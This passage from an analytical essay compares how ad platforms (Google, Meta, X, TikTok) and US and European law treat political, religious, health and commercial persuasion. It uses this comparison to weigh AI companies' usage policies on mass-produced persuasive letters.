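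Meta's category is wider and covers social issues as well as elections. Meta requires authorization and a "Paid for by" label for these ads, and keeps them in a public library for seven years. In its plans for the US midterm elections, Meta (2026) counted more than 18 million US entries in the library. Both companies also make political advertisers disclose realistic AI-generated images, video or audio of things that did not happen. Neither disclosure rule covers text, so a campaign would not have to disclose that a language model wrote all the text in its ad.

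The platforms check the qualifications of sellers of health products. Google's *Healthcare and medicines* requires online pharmacies, drug manufacturers, addiction clinics and US health insurers to obtain certification, often based on a license or an outside body's accreditation. A license is some evidence that a pharmacist is competent, but no comparable document could show that a candidate or a preacher is right, so the platforms only identify who is paying for political ads.

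A subject-based rule can treat both sides equally, as Google's rule on abortion ads does. In the United States, the United Kingdom and Ireland, Google requires anyone who advertises on searches about getting an abortion to be certified as either a provider or a non-provider. The requirement covers both clinics and centers that try to talk women out of abortion. Meta can treat the same subject as politics rather than health. Femia (2025), writing for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, reports that Meta says its social-issue rules may apply to a range of abortion-related content. Advocates of abortion pills find it hard to tell when an educational ad falls under these rules.

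Religious ads get no such checks. Meta's *Introduction to the Advertising Standards* has no category for them, so a church can advertise under the ordinary rules. Google also accepts religious ads, with local exceptions. In Singapore, it bars ads that seek to influence opinion on matters of public controversy and gives race and religion as key examples. Match2One, a smaller advertising service, has a stricter policy. Its *Limited Content* forbids ads that promote religious ideas or try to convert people, and allows ads for places of worship only in connection with a specific event, such as a carol concert.

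TikTok bans political ads, and Liberties, a European civil liberties organization, has monitored the ban in Hungary. X allows political campaigning ads from certified advertisers in the United States.

### Restricting the message and restricting the audience

A platform can restrict what ads say or how advertisers target people. For religion, Google and Meta mostly restrict targeting. Google's *Personalized advertising* lists places of worship and religious guidance among its "sensitive interest categories". Google's reasons are that beliefs are deeply personal and that advertisers could use them to sort people by stigma.

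Google's *Restricted targeting in personalised advertising* allows a church to run ads but not to aim them with its own data, so it cannot upload a list of names or follow people who have visited its website. It can still use audiences that Google has assembled without sensitive information, including some based on age or life events. Google applies the same restriction to political content and much health content. It restricts election ads further, letting buyers choose an audience only by place, age, gender and the material the ad appears beside.

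Meta removed many of its religious targeting options in January 2022. In *Updating Meta's Detailed Targeting options starting January 19, 2022*, Chen (2021) gave "Catholic Church" and "Jewish holidays" as examples, along with "Chemotherapy" and various political causes. She explained that civil rights experts and policymakers had urged Meta to prevent advertisers from abusing such options.

Meta also lets advertisers describe what they offer but not imply that they know something private about the viewer, such as their faith or illness. Meta's *Privacy Violations and Personal Attributes* permits "Date Christian singles!" but not "Are you Christian?", and "Depression counseling" but not "Depression getting you down?" On its own, this rule could make targeting harder to notice without making it rarer, which is a drawback if manipulation consists of hidden influence. The rule works better alongside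 the removal of the targeting options, because the advertiser then has less to hide.

X forbids advertisers from targeting people by religion, health or political belief, except that certified political campaigns in the United States may target by political affiliation, according to its *Targeting of Sensitive Categories*. The exception lets a certified campaign target conservatives but doesn't let a diocese target Catholics.

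A limit on targeting can feel like a limit on the message to a sender whose whole subject is religion. Charisma News reported that a Christian publisher wanted to show ads to people who had already visited its website, but Google refused because the ad and the site referred to Jesus or the Bible. Google told the publisher to remove the references or use another type of ad. Christian Today's *Christian publisher claims Google won't run its ads because of religious content* quotes a Google spokesperson as saying that the company accepts ads from Christian institutions and restricts only how they personalize them. The publisher could still advertise its Bible program, but it had lost a way of reaching the people most likely to want it.

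Techdirt (2021), in a case study of religious advertisers on YouTube, asks whether Google should let advertisers target people by religion if those people have identified themselves as members of a group or opted in. Explicit consent would remove much of the privacy objection, but visiting a website is weaker evidence of consent. A teenager who reads about another faith on the family computer, for example, has not agreed to let ads for that faith appear when his parents use the computer.

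The rule as written covers every faith, so it does not discriminate by viewpoint. The American Center for Law and Justice, a conservative legal group, alleges that Google used it to turn away a Christian games app for ideological reasons, and an opinion column in TheBlaze repeats the charge. To support that charge, the group would need to show that Google enforces the rule more strictly against Christians than against others.

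The customer with 500 names would get different results from each company if he bought ads instead of writing letters.

| Ad for | OpenAI | Google in the US | Meta in the US |
|---|---|---|---|
| A church | Probably refused | Accepted, but he cannot use his list | Accepted, if the wording does not imply the viewer's faith |
| A statewide ballot measure | Refused | Verification, a label and very limited targeting | Authorization, a label and a public archive |
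| A meal subscription | Accepted | Accepted, and he may use a list | Accepted |
| A flu vaccine | Possible for an approved advertiser | Certification for some sellers; probably no list | Accepted under health rules; ads against vaccination refused |

Google groups religion, politics and health together and restricts ordinary commerce less. But it bars all advertisers from targeting people by personal hardship, so even the meal company cannot target the widow because of her bereavement. Google also forbids personalized ads that threaten people with bad outcomes unless they act, which would apply to a warning about hell and perhaps to a blunt one about flu.

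### The withdrawal from political advertising in the EU

In autumn 2025, Google and Meta stopped selling political ads in the European Union, where a new regulation on the transparency and targeting of such ads was taking effect. Kroeber-Riel (2024) had announced Google's decision a year earlier in *An update on political advertising in the European Union*. BetaNews' *Google is making YouTube and other services delightfully free of political ads* quotes her explanation that the regulation defined political ads so broadly that Google could not reliably identify them at scale, and that nobody had dependable data on every local election in 27 countries.

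Meta's *Ending Political, Electoral and Social Issue Advertising in the EU* (2025) objected to legal uncertainty and to targeting limits that would make ads less relevant. The companies also had money at stake. Euronews (2025) pointed to compliance costs and disclosure duties, and UTS (2026) noted that the law could undercut a business model that depends on user data. Neither company said it was withdrawing to protect voters from political ads. Meta called these ads a vital part of modern politics, so its ban is poor evidence that they do harm.

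Pulse-Z estimates the spending removed from the market at about €87 million a year, based on 2024, a European Parliament election year. EDMO, a European network of fact-checkers and researchers, found that the bans reduced the visible volume of political ads in Hungary's 2026 election, but campaigns adapted. Hungary's ruling party, Fidesz, ran more than 4,000 ads on Meta inviting people to join its online groups. Google filed similar recruitment ads under headings such as "Autos and Vehicles".

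SEE Check's *The Consequences of Meta's Political Ad Ban* reports a count by the research organization Political Capital, which found that 14 Fidesz candidates placed 181 Facebook ads in January 2026 and that Meta removed only 19 of them as political. The others promoted surveys, local events or the candidate's personal image and avoided party branding. The count covers one party in one month and does not measure the ads' effect on votes. Meta missed about nine in ten of the ads even though known candidates had placed them, and an AI company that sees only a draft may not know who the sender is.

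Observers disagree about whether the bans helped. Arning's *To Ban or not to Ban*, written for Liberties, argues that paid political content remained but became harder to find. UTS reports that journalists at the Hungarian fact-checking outlet Lakmusz consider the overall effect positive. Both views could be right if there were fewer political ads but the public knew less about those that remained.

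Past political ads have also become harder to study. AlgoSoc's *What data reveals about Meta and Google's political ad ban* (2025) criticizes Google for deleting seven years of European records. Google's notice, reproduced in Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Ads Updates EU Political Content Policy For September 2025*, describes a less drastic change, in which Google closed the dedicated report but promised to keep the old election ads in its general archive, subject to its retention rules.

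Meta's ban extends to social issues, which gave charities reason to worry. Philea (2025), an association of foundations, warned that most ads from civil society organizations would disappear from Meta's platforms. In a later European Fundraising Association survey of 170 organizations, reported by the advertising company Adnuntius, most said the regulation was harming their freedom of expression and ability to operate. Organizations that had suffered were probably more likely to answer, and the survey recorded their own assessments, not measured losses in donations.

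Who Targets Me's *Meta and Google's Ad Ban Upends Political Campaigning in Europe* observed that some fundraising ads, including those of Médecins Sans Frontières and UNICEF, seemed to be continuing while enforcement varied. A charity apparently runs less risk of having an ad blocked if it asks for money to treat malaria than if it asks for a law to prevent it. OpenAI similarly allows disease awareness but not policy advocacy. Who Targets Me also predicted that the ban would hurt voters, because without paid targeting, local politicians in Paris would depend on ordinary posts, which Meta's algorithm might show to people in Perpignan.

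### Which of these reasons apply to a drafting tool?

OpenAI says its placement rules are meant to protect users' trust and to provide a suitable environment for advertisers. The industry calls the second purpose brand safety. A maker of frying pans, for example, does not want its ad beside an argument about abortion. This concern hardly applies to a tool that drafts messages, because a letter has no ad beside it. An AI company might still dislike being known for mass evangelism, but a rule made for that reason would protect the company's image rather than the reader. Both OpenAI and Meta reserve the right to refuse any ad for business reasons, while public transit agencies in the United States, for example, have less freedom to do so.

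Legal duties such as naming the payer and keeping an archive make most sense for a company that sells and displays the ad. An AI company could have its model add a disclosure to a letter, but the user could delete it before sending the letter. The company also could not archive what people sent, because it sees only the drafts.

Reviewing messages would also be harder for an AI company. Meta checks a finished ad, its targeting and the page it links to, usually within a day and before anyone sees the ad. A letter may go through ten drafts in ChatGPT and change again in the user's email program. That pushes an AI company toward broad rules that software can apply quickly. Meta's European ban shows the risk of such rules, since it blocked ads from charities while many candidates' ads got through.

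Of the purposes behind advertising rules, protecting listeners applies best to AI policies. Meta says some of its rules are stricter for ads because ads reach people who never chose to follow the advertiser. A widow who receives an unexpected letter is in the same position, whatever its subject. But a man who asks ChatGPT for arguments about God has invited the persuasion, so this reason does little to justify restricting the answer.

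Google's rule against exploiting hardship might be easier to apply to AI drafting than to advertising. An ad reviewer sees one text and its audience settings. A user who wants a model to write a message that draws on a widow's bereavement has to tell the model about it, so the sensitive fact and the request appear in the same conversation. The AI company can then object to how the user wants to use her bereavement, whether the message is commercial or religious.

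### Buying attention and speaking for oneself

Someone could object that advertising is the wrong model, because an advertiser buys other people's attention while a person drafting a letter is exercising his own speech. Meta relied on a similar distinction in Europe, where politicians may still post whatever its ordinary rules allow but cannot pay to spread it further. If a platform refuses a pastor's ad, he can still preach, post and write to his congregation. But a writing tool that refuses to help with religious persuasion affects all three.

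This objection is convincing for a sermon or a single letter, and it counts heavily against copying OpenAI's advertising rule on religion into its usage policies. It is weaker for the 500 messages, which also take up the attention of people who did not ask for them and cost the sender almost nothing. OpenAI recommends starting with a maximum bid of $3 to $5 for ads that charge by the click. At those prices, 500 visits to a church's website could cost up to $2,500, so an advertiser has some reason to be selective. Someone who can generate and email 500 tailored letters for a few dollars has much less reason to leave anyone out.

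The objection also assumes that the words belong to the user. If the user supplies only a list and a goal, the model chooses the arguments and decides how to bring up each person's loss. But a candidate who reads out a speechwriter's text is still exercising her own speech, and the same seems true of a pastor who adopts a letter Claude wrote, though he may have a weaker claim to the 499 letters he never read.

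## How do speech law and election law rank the four kinds of persuasion?

American courts protect political and religious persuasion more strongly than product advertising. OpenAI's usage policies instead restrict political persuasion more than commercial persuasion, so a meal company may use ChatGPT in ways that a ballot campaign may not. European lawmakers are closer to OpenAI's approach, because they regulate political advertising more heavily than most product advertising.

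### The pastor's signs

The First Amendment to the US Constitution limits the government's power to restrict speech. The hardest test courts apply, strict scrutiny, requires the government to prove that a restriction serves a compelling interest and is narrowly tailored to it. Few laws pass this test, and Law360's *How Litigants Are Testing Conversion Therapy Ruling's Scope* repeats a common description of it as strict in theory but fatal in fact.

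The leading case on when this test applies, the Supreme Court's *Reed v. Town of Gilbert* (2015), involved a small Arizona church that owned no building and put up 15 to 20 signs each weekend to tell people where its service would be. The town regulated temporary signs by their content. A sign stating a general idea could be up to 20 square feet and stay up indefinitely. An election sign could be up to 32 square feet in some places and go up 60 days before a primary. But a sign directing people to a church service or another nonprofit event could be only six square feet, could go up no more than 12 hours before the event, and had to come down within an hour afterwards. Officials cited the church twice and confiscated one of its signs.

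The church won. The town did not object to the church's beliefs, but the Court held that motive didn't matter because a later official could use the same categories to suppress speech. A rule that sorts messages by subject therefore faces strict scrutiny even if it treats every side of the subject equally. The town's code failed because its reasons, appearance and traffic safety, applied just as well to the signs it favored. The Court added that a sharply worded ideological sign would, if anything, distract a driver more than directions to a church.

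The Court also said that a law that banned sound trucks only for political speech would be subject-based, even if it covered every party. OpenAI's campaigning rule closely resembles that ban. If a state enacted OpenAI's rule as a law, a court would almost certainly apply strict scrutiny, and the state would have to explain why it restricted campaigns but not insurers or missionaries. The state could answer that election results bind everyone, but judges distrust official limits on speech most when they apply to elections.

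### Rules about place and method

After *Reed*, some lower courts treated a rule as subject-based whenever an official had to read a message to apply it. The Supreme Court rejected that reading in *City of Austin v. Reagan National Advertising* (2022). Austin let businesses put digital signs on their own premises but did not let billboard owners digitize signs that advertised things elsewhere. An official has to read a billboard to know which kind it is, but the majority treated the rule as neutral on its face because it depended on location and did not disfavor any topic. Courts apply only intermediate scrutiny to a neutral rule, which requires a significant government interest and a reasonably close fit between the rule and that interest.

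The majority also said that a city can't escape strict scrutiny by replacing the words "political signs" with "signs designed to influence the outcome of an election". A state therefore couldn't save a ban on AI campaign letters by defining the letters by their purpose. It would have a better chance with a daily limit on unsolicited machine-written messages, because the limit would depend on the number of messages and apply equally to the church, the campaign and the meal company.

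A law against manipulation would be harder to defend than a law against fraud. Fraud is one of a few categories of speech that governments have long restricted, and courts do not presume that fraud laws are unconstitutional. But the Supreme Court refused in 2012 to extend that treatment to false statements in general. A law against manipulative appeals would go further still, since officials would have to decide how much a sermon may appeal to guilt. An AI company can adopt such a rule for its own products, so its conduct-based rules can restrict far more than a state's could.

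### The lower tier for selling

Advertising for products gets a more forgiving test, which comes from *Central Hudson Gas & Electric v. Public Service Commission* (1980). New York had barred electric utilities from promoting the use of electricity. The Court set out four steps for judging such a restriction:

1. The advertising must concern a lawful activity and not be misleading. Otherwise the state may ban it.
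2. The state's interest in restricting it must be substantial.
3. The restriction must directly advance that interest.
4. The restriction must not be more extensive than necessary.

New York's ban served the state's substantial interest in saving energy. But it failed at the fourth step, because it also stopped utilities from promoting devices that would have saved energy.

Under this test, a state could ban a misleading ad for a meal subscription without going past the first step. In an earlier case about drug prices, the Court had given two reasons for protecting commercial speech less. A seller can usually check claims about its own product, and the profit motive makes regulation unlikely to silence the seller altogether. The first reason is awkward to apply to religion, because nobody can check the church's central claim. American law treats this as a reason to keep officials from judging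 the claim, but it is also a reason for concern if the aim is to protect the widow from false promises.

The lower tier still protects a good deal of targeted selling. Vermont barred drug companies from using pharmacy records of each doctor's prescriptions to tailor their sales pitches, unless the doctor consented. In *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011), the Court struck down the law because it singled out marketing and marketers while allowing other people to use the same records. A law that banned tailored sales letters but allowed other tailored letters would face a similar objection.

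States have more freedom to require disclosures from sellers. *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985) concerned an Ohio lawyer who advertised that clients who lost would owe no legal fees but didn't mention that they might owe court costs. The Court held that a state may require an advertiser to include factual, uncontroversial information about its services if the requirement is reasonably related to preventing deception and not unduly burdensome.

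In *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), the Court declined to apply this rule to a California law on crisis pregnancy centers, which try to dissuade women from having abortions. The law made licensed centers post a notice that the state offered free or low-cost services, including abortion. The notice was accurate, but it described the state's services instead of the centers' own, and the Court did not consider abortion an uncontroversial topic.

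If a state wanted to make every sender of AI-written letters disclose the use of AI, it could probably impose that requirement most easily on the meal company. It would have to meet a harder legal test for the ballot campaign and the church, because neither is selling anything. Anthropic's disclosure rule for mass mailings, by contrast, applies to campaigns but not to shops.

### Health advice after *Chiles*

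The legal rank of health persuasion depends on the speaker and the setting. A drug company's ad is commercial speech, while a citizen's argument for or against vaccination in a newspaper is part of public debate. Until 2026, it was less clear how far a state could control what licensed professionals say to their patients.

Kaley Chiles, a counselor in Colorado, challenged a 2019 state law that barred licensed counselors from trying to change a minor's sexual orientation or gender identity. She used no drugs or physical techniques and said she worked only toward goals her clients chose. The law let her support a client who was exploring an identity or going through a gender transition, but not help one who wanted to change in the other direction. Colorado argued that the law regulated a treatment and that any effect on speech was incidental.

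In the Supreme Court's *Chiles v. Salazar* (2026), eight of nine justices sided with Chiles. Justice Neil Gorsuch wrote for the majority that talk therapy does not become conduct because a state calls it a treatment. As applied to her conversations, Colorado's law restricted speech by viewpoint, which the Court treats as worse than restricting it by subject. Colorado compared its law to malpractice claims, but a malpractice plaintiff must prove an injury, while Colorado could punish a counselor for the conversation itself. Gorsuch also pointed out that psychiatrists once classified homosexuality as a disorder. On Colorado's theory, a state at that time could have barred counselors from affirming their gay clients.

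The Court sent the case back for the lower courts to apply a stricter test, rather than striking down the whole law (Howe, 2026, *Supreme Court sides with therapist in challenge to Colorado's ban*). Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, the only dissenter, argued that a state may regulate speech that forms part of medical care, just as it regulates the rest of that care. She cited evidence that the therapy doesn't work and causes lasting psychological harm. Her objection is serious because the words are the treatment in talk therapy, and bad treatment can injure a patient whether or not it involves a drug.

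Justice Elena Kagan agreed with the majority, but in a concurrence joined by Justice Sonia Sotomayor, she suggested that a subject-based rule for medical care might deserve lighter review if it took no side. The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a blog written mostly by law professors, compares this concurrence with her similar opinion in *Reed*. There she argued that courts could relax their review where there was no realistic possibility that the government was suppressing ideas, but not where a law restricted discussion of an entire topic in public debate. Her approach would help a neutral rule about doctors' advice much more than a ban on campaign messages, and it would not help a state that copied Meta's one-sided policy on vaccine ads.

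NetChoice, a trade association of internet companies, argues that under *Chiles*, legislatures also cannot bar AI systems from making certain recommendations and call the ban a regulation of business conduct. Its members would benefit if courts agreed. The argument is plausible where a law suppresses one side of a debate, but the case involved a person speaking to her own clients, and the Court did not decide whether a chatbot's answers deserve the same protection.

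### Why the First Amendment does not bind OpenAI

None of these cases gives a campaign the right to use ChatGPT. The First Amendment restricts only the government, which lawyers call the state action requirement. In 2019 the Supreme Court applied this requirement to a private nonprofit that ran public-access television channels in Manhattan and had suspended two producers. *Private Publishers Aren't State Actors*, a post on Eric Goldman's blog, quotes the majority: "The Free Speech Clause does not prohibit private abridgment of speech." If a nonprofit running channels that state law required could suspend people without violating the First Amendment, a company can surely decline to write a campaign's letters. The answer might change if officials coerced the company into refusing.

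A private company may have First Amendment rights of its own. Florida and Texas passed laws in 2021 to limit how large social media companies moderate posts, and Texas forbade them to remove or demote a post because of its viewpoint. In *Moody v. NetChoice, LLC* (2024), the Supreme Court sent both cases back because the lower courts had not examined everything the laws covered. But the majority added that a platform makes protected editorial choices when it applies its own content rules to its main feed. The Court also held that a state may not restrict private speech to correct the balance of viewpoints on platforms, as Texas wanted to do.

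A state that ordered OpenAI to treat campaigns like churches and shops would therefore face a strong objection, though ChatGPT differs from a social media feed. A platform assembles other people's posts into its own product, while ChatGPT writes a letter for one customer, who sends it under his own name. OpenAI could compare itself to a speechwriter who turns down a candidate. The state could reply that OpenAI is more like a company that makes word processors, which expresses nothing when a customer types. *Moody* protects a company only where it is engaged in its own expression, so a court would have to choose between these comparisons.

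McBrien (2024), in *In NetChoice Cases, Supreme Court Labels a Surprisingly Narrow Class*, reads *Moody* as covering mainly a platform's enforcement of its own content guidelines. In a concurrence excerpted by The Volokh Conspiracy, Justice Amy Coney Barrett thought an algorithm was protected when it carried out its owners' decision to exclude a message, but questioned whether this would hold if the owners told an AI tool to remove "hateful" content and let it judge what was hateful. On this reasoning, OpenAI's written ban on campaigning might be easier to defend as the company's own choice than a vague instruction to avoid manipulation, which leaves the model to decide what counts.

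### Is the reversed ranking inconsistent?

A critic could still say that an AI company should respect the values behind the First Amendment even though the amendment does not bind it. Judges rank political speech highest partly because citizens need it to govern themselves. On that view, a company that helps people sell dinners but won't help them argue about a ballot measure is favoring the less important kind of speech.

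However, judges also protect political speech because officials have a stake in elections. A governor with the power to restrict campaign letters could use it against her opponent. OpenAI does not hold office, and a campaign it turns away can use Claude, hire a writer or write its own letters. The legal ranking mostly settles who may restrict speech by force, not what a company should help produce. Someone can consistently think that the state must never ban campaign letters and that a company may refuse to mass-produce them.

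That defense is weaker when the company has a stake in the outcome. Suppose a state votes on a measure to make AI developers liable for harm their models cause. OpenAI's ban applies equally to both sides, but the side with more money can more easily pay people to write its letters. The ban also affects candidates unevenly in ordinary elections, because a well-known incumbent may need mass messaging less than a challenger does. This unevenness would matter more if every leading developer adopted the same ban, because campaigns would then have no comparable tool.

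The reversed ranking is not in itself inconsistent, but it means American speech law gives OpenAI little support for treating politics as the subject that most needs a ban. OpenAI has to justify that with facts about AI persuasion or with a different view of elections, such as the one behind Europe's advertising rules.

### Who has to say who paid

American election law mostly lets campaigns say what they like but makes them disclose who is paying. Under federal law, a political committee must identify itself on its public advertising. Other people must do so when they pay for public advertising that expressly calls for a federal candidate's election or defeat. Broadcast ads that merely mention a candidate shortly before an election can also trigger disclosure. In *Citizens United v. FEC* (2010), the Supreme Court struck down limits on independent spending by corporations but upheld disclosure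 rules by eight votes to one.

For bulk mail and committees' emails, the federal threshold is more than 500 "substantially similar" messages. Federal rules count letters as similar if they share a template and differ only in details such as the recipient's name, job or location. That definition fits a mail merge, but a language model can write each letter from scratch, with different arguments for each reader. A committee could then claim that no two of the thousands of messages it sent were substantially similar, though a regulator might reject the claim.

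The customer's ballot measure falls outside these federal rules, which cover only candidates for federal office. States set their own rules for ballot campaigns, within limits. In *McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission* (1995), the Court sided with a woman whom Ohio had fined $100 for handing out unsigned leaflets against a school tax, holding that the state could not forbid all anonymous campaign literature. It is uncertain how far this protection for a lone leafleter would extend to a citizen who used a model to write to a whole town.

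### What courts have done with election deepfakes

California went beyond disclosure in 2024. AB 2655 required large platforms to remove or label certain AI-generated fakes about elections. AB 2839 let people sue those who distributed realistic AI-generated fakes likely to harm a candidate's reputation or electoral chances. It exempted parody only if it was labeled. Christopher Kohls, who makes political parody videos, and other plaintiffs challenged both laws.

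Judge John Mendez struck down both laws in August 2025. He ruled that AB 2655 conflicted with Section 230, the federal law that shields platforms from liability for what users post. In the U.S. District Court's *Kohls v. Bonta* (2025), he struck down AB 2839 on free speech grounds. Daily Journal's *Judge strikes down California deepfake law as unconstitutional* (2025) quotes his finding that the law discriminated by "content, viewpoint, and speaker". AB 2839 focused on harm and did not cover fakes that flattered a candidate, which helps to explain the finding about viewpoint. Mendez accepted that California had a compelling interest in fair elections, according to Bloomberg Law's *California Parody Labels Law Nixed Because They 'Kill the Joke'* (2025), but held that the state had not chosen the least restrictive way to serve it.

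California appealed, and the parties filed briefs up to March 2026, according to HLLI's *Kohls v. Bonta*, written by a law firm on the challengers' side. A narrower law might survive. Jeff Kosseff, a legal scholar, told Ars Technica reporter Belanger that states could possibly regulate deepfakes that mislead people about how to vote. A false polling date is easy to check, and correcting it favors no party. Anthropic also forbids misleading information about voting procedures, so its policy here is close to what a state could probably enact.

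Minnesota has kept its law against deepfakes meant to influence elections, mainly because its challengers have failed on procedure. In February 2026 a federal appeals court denied a request to suspend the law from Mary Franson, a state legislator who had waited 16 months to ask, according to Bloomberg Law's *Minnesota Political Deepfake Ban to Stay in Place During Lawsuit* (2026). X Corp., the owner of the social network X, sued separately. A judge first put its constitutional claims on hold but let its Section 230 claim proceed, according to internetcases' *Court gives X opportunity to raise Section 230 claim in deepfake case* (2025). Law360's *X Corp. v. Ellison* notes that in December 2025 the judge denied the company an early victory because it had not shown that the law could harm it. None of these decisions settled whether the law is constitutional, so they offer little support to other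 states that want to copy it.

The subject of a fake affects how easily a state can defend a law against it. A newer Minnesota law against AI-generated intimate images targets the companies that provide the technology. A guest on MPR News (2026) thought it would be much easier to defend than California's election law, which covered protected political speech. American courts thus make it hard for a state to punish even a deceptive video about a candidate, while OpenAI forbids its customers to mass-produce even honest letters about one.

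### Political advertising in Europe

The EU's Regulation 2024/900, which led Google and Meta to stop selling political ads there, covers much more than American disclosure law. It applies to messages by or for political actors, unless they are purely private or commercial. It also applies to messages from anyone else that are likely and designed to influence an election, a referendum, voting behavior or legislation. Political advertising is usually paid for, but it doesn't have to be, because the definition includes a campaign's in-house work. The definition excludes opinions that people express in a personal capacity.

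Each political ad must carry a label that identifies it as political, names the sponsor, and states which vote or law it concerns and whether it was targeted. For online ads, a sponsor may use personal data for targeting only if it collected the data directly from the person and that person explicitly consented to its use for political advertising. The sponsor may not profile people by sensitive traits, such as religion or health, even with consent. An organization's newsletter to its own members or subscribers is exempt if it does not use personal data to select recipients or tailor the message.

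If the customer with 500 names emailed his ballot letters as part of a campaign in the EU, he would probably break the targeting rule because, although he obtained the list lawfully, the widow never agreed to let a campaign use her bereavement. The regulation wouldn't cover the church's invitation, but a letter from the church to the same people about a bill on assisted dying could count as political advertising. Like OpenAI's policy, the regulation singles out politics, but it covers legislation as well as elections and permits honest mass persuasion that doesn't rely on personal data.

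Some European countries go further and ban paid political ads on television and radio. In *Animal Defenders International v. the United Kingdom* (2013), a campaign group wanted to broadcast an ad showing a girl in chains in an animal's cage, followed by a chimpanzee in the same position. British law forbade the ad because the group's aims were political, but would have allowed a drinks company to use a chimpanzee in an ad in the same slot. The European Court of Human Rights upheld the ban by nine votes to eight. The majority accepted that Britain could stop wealthy groups from buying influence over public debate through a powerful medium, and noted that the campaign group could still use other media, including the internet. It also accepted that judging each ad separately might lead to arbitrary decisions.

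This is the nearest legal precedent for OpenAI's approach, since the court accepted a broad ban on one subject even though nobody had accused the ad of deceiving anyone. The same court had earlier accepted an Irish ban on religious broadcast ads, so it did not regard politics as the only subject that could justify special treatment. But the court's reasoning about money applies poorly to AI, because television time is scarce and expensive, while a language model makes persuasion cheap for poor campaigns as well as rich ones. Its reasoning about the power of the medium is a better parallel, though how well it applies depends on how persuasive AI is.

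### European rules on manipulation and personal data

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act makes no distinction by subject. It prohibits AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behavior, if the techniques appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision and cause or are reasonably likely to cause significant harm. Where significant harm is likely, it also prohibits exploiting people's vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a "specific social or economic situation", a phrase that also appears in Anthropic's usage policy.

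These conditions make the ban narrow. An honest letter to the widow would probably be lawful whether it promoted a church, a ballot measure, a meal plan or a vaccine. A chatbot that used her grief to weaken her judgment until she gave away her savings might be unlawful, whichever cause received the money. Significant harm is easier to prove when someone loses her savings than when she casts a vote she regrets, so even this neutral rule may protect people better in some domains than in others.

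European data protection law classifies the reader's personal data rather than the message. Article 9 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) prohibits organizations from processing data that reveal political opinions, religious or philosophical beliefs, or health, among other things, unless an exception such as explicit consent applies. Because the article covers philosophical beliefs, it protects an atheist's convictions as well as a Catholic's. Churches and parties may use such data about their own members and regular contacts under certain safeguards, but this exception does not cover data about strangers they want to recruit.

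Article 26(3) of the Digital Services Act also bars online platforms from showing people ads based on profiling with these sensitive kinds of data, even with their consent. A platform may show a church's ad to everyone over 65, but it may not use a profile of who is Catholic to target ads for frying pans. The customer's list contains ages and life events, which are personal data but not usually sensitive. The special rules therefore don't cover the widow's letter, although they would cover one that mentioned her heart condition.

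| Legal regime | What it separates | Why |
|---|---|---|
| First Amendment | Politics and religion from product advertising; health depends on the speaker and setting | Officials should not judge ideas; sellers can check their own claims |
| US federal disclosure law | Messages about federal candidates from other persuasion | Voters should know who pays |
| State election deepfake laws | Fakes about elections from other fakes | To protect elections; courts have struck down California's versions |
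| EU Regulation 2024/900 | Politics, including legislation, from the other three | Voters should know the sponsor and control the use of their data |
| UK ban on political broadcast ads | Political ads from product ads | To stop wealthy groups from buying influence |
| AI Act, Article 5 | None of the four | Manipulation can cause serious harm on any subject |
| GDPR, Article 9, and Digital Services Act, Article 26(3) | Data on politics, religion and health from ordinary consumer data | Misuse can expose people to discrimination |

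## How has the law handled attempts to convert people?

American courts protect attempts to convert people about as strongly as they protect political argument. The European Court of Human Rights also protects them, but lets governments punish what it calls improper proselytism. About a dozen Indian states have made it a crime to convert people by force, fraud or "allurement". Some of these states define allurement so broadly that it can include a place at a good school.

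### Missionaries at the door

Much of the American law comes from cases about Jehovah's Witnesses, who preach from door to door. On Palm Sunday in 1938, Newton Cantwell and his two sons did so in a heavily Catholic neighborhood of New Haven, Connecticut, offering to play people a record that attacked the Catholic Church. Connecticut required anyone soliciting for a religious cause to get a permit, and an official could refuse it if he decided the cause wasn't truly religious.

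In *Cantwell v. Connecticut* (1940), the U.S. Supreme Court struck down the permit requirement because it let an official judge what counts as a religion. The Court also overturned one son's conviction for breach of the peace. He had asked two Catholic men for permission to play the record and left when it enraged them. States could still punish fraud and, as Annenberg Classroom's *Ban On Religious Solicitation Struck Down* notes, set reasonable rules about the time, place and manner of religious activity.

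In *Murdock v. Pennsylvania* (1943), a city had required door-to-door sellers to pay a license fee, including Jehovah's Witnesses who asked 25 cents for a book. The Supreme Court ruled five to four that the city could not tax missionaries this way, and that selling tracts does not turn evangelism into commerce. By that reasoning, a church's letter that ends with a request for money is still religious persuasion.

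But missionaries have no greater rights than other advocates. The International Society for Krishna Consciousness wanted its members to walk around the Minnesota State Fair handing out literature and asking for donations, which the group regarded as a religious ritual. The fair required everyone, including businesses and charities, to do both from a rented booth. In *Heffron v. ISKCON* (1981), the Court upheld the rule because it controlled crowds and applied to everyone. Members could still walk around and talk to people about their faith.

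Stratton, a village in Ohio, went further and required a permit from the mayor's office before anyone could enter private property to promote a "cause". In *Watchtower Bible & Tract Society v. Village of Stratton* (2002), the U.S. Supreme Court struck down the requirement for religious and political canvassers alike. The justices suggested that a permit rule limited to commercial activity and requests for money might have survived. They also pointed out that residents could put up "No Solicitation" signs.

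The sign lets each resident, rather than the mayor, decide whom to turn away. An AI company cannot easily offer anything similar to the widow on the list of 500 names. She doesn't know that someone is using a model to write to her, and the company doesn't know who would rather not receive such letters.

### Religion as a subject and as a viewpoint

Courts treat viewpoint-based rules as worse than subject-based ones, but three Supreme Court cases made the two much harder to tell apart when the subject is religion.

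In *Lamb's Chapel* (1993), a school district let outside groups use its buildings for social and civic purposes but not for religious ones. It turned away a church that wanted to show films that gave a Christian perspective on raising children. Because other speakers could use the rooms to discuss raising children, the Court held that the district had excluded a viewpoint.

*Rosenberger v. University of Virginia* (1995) concerned a university that paid to print student publications, except those that mainly promoted a belief about God or "an ultimate reality". The university refused to pay for *Wide Awake*, which discussed racism, pregnancy and stress from a Christian perspective. Four dissenting justices considered this a subject-based rule because it treated all religions, and atheists, alike. The majority answered that a debate can have more than two sides, so a rule that excludes both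 believers and atheists still removes two perspectives on stress while leaving the others.

In *Good News Club v. Milford Central School* (2001), the Supreme Court held that a school that let other groups teach morals and character could not refuse a Christian club that taught them through the Bible. The club was for children aged 6 to 12, and its meetings consisted of songs, Bible lessons and memorizing scripture.

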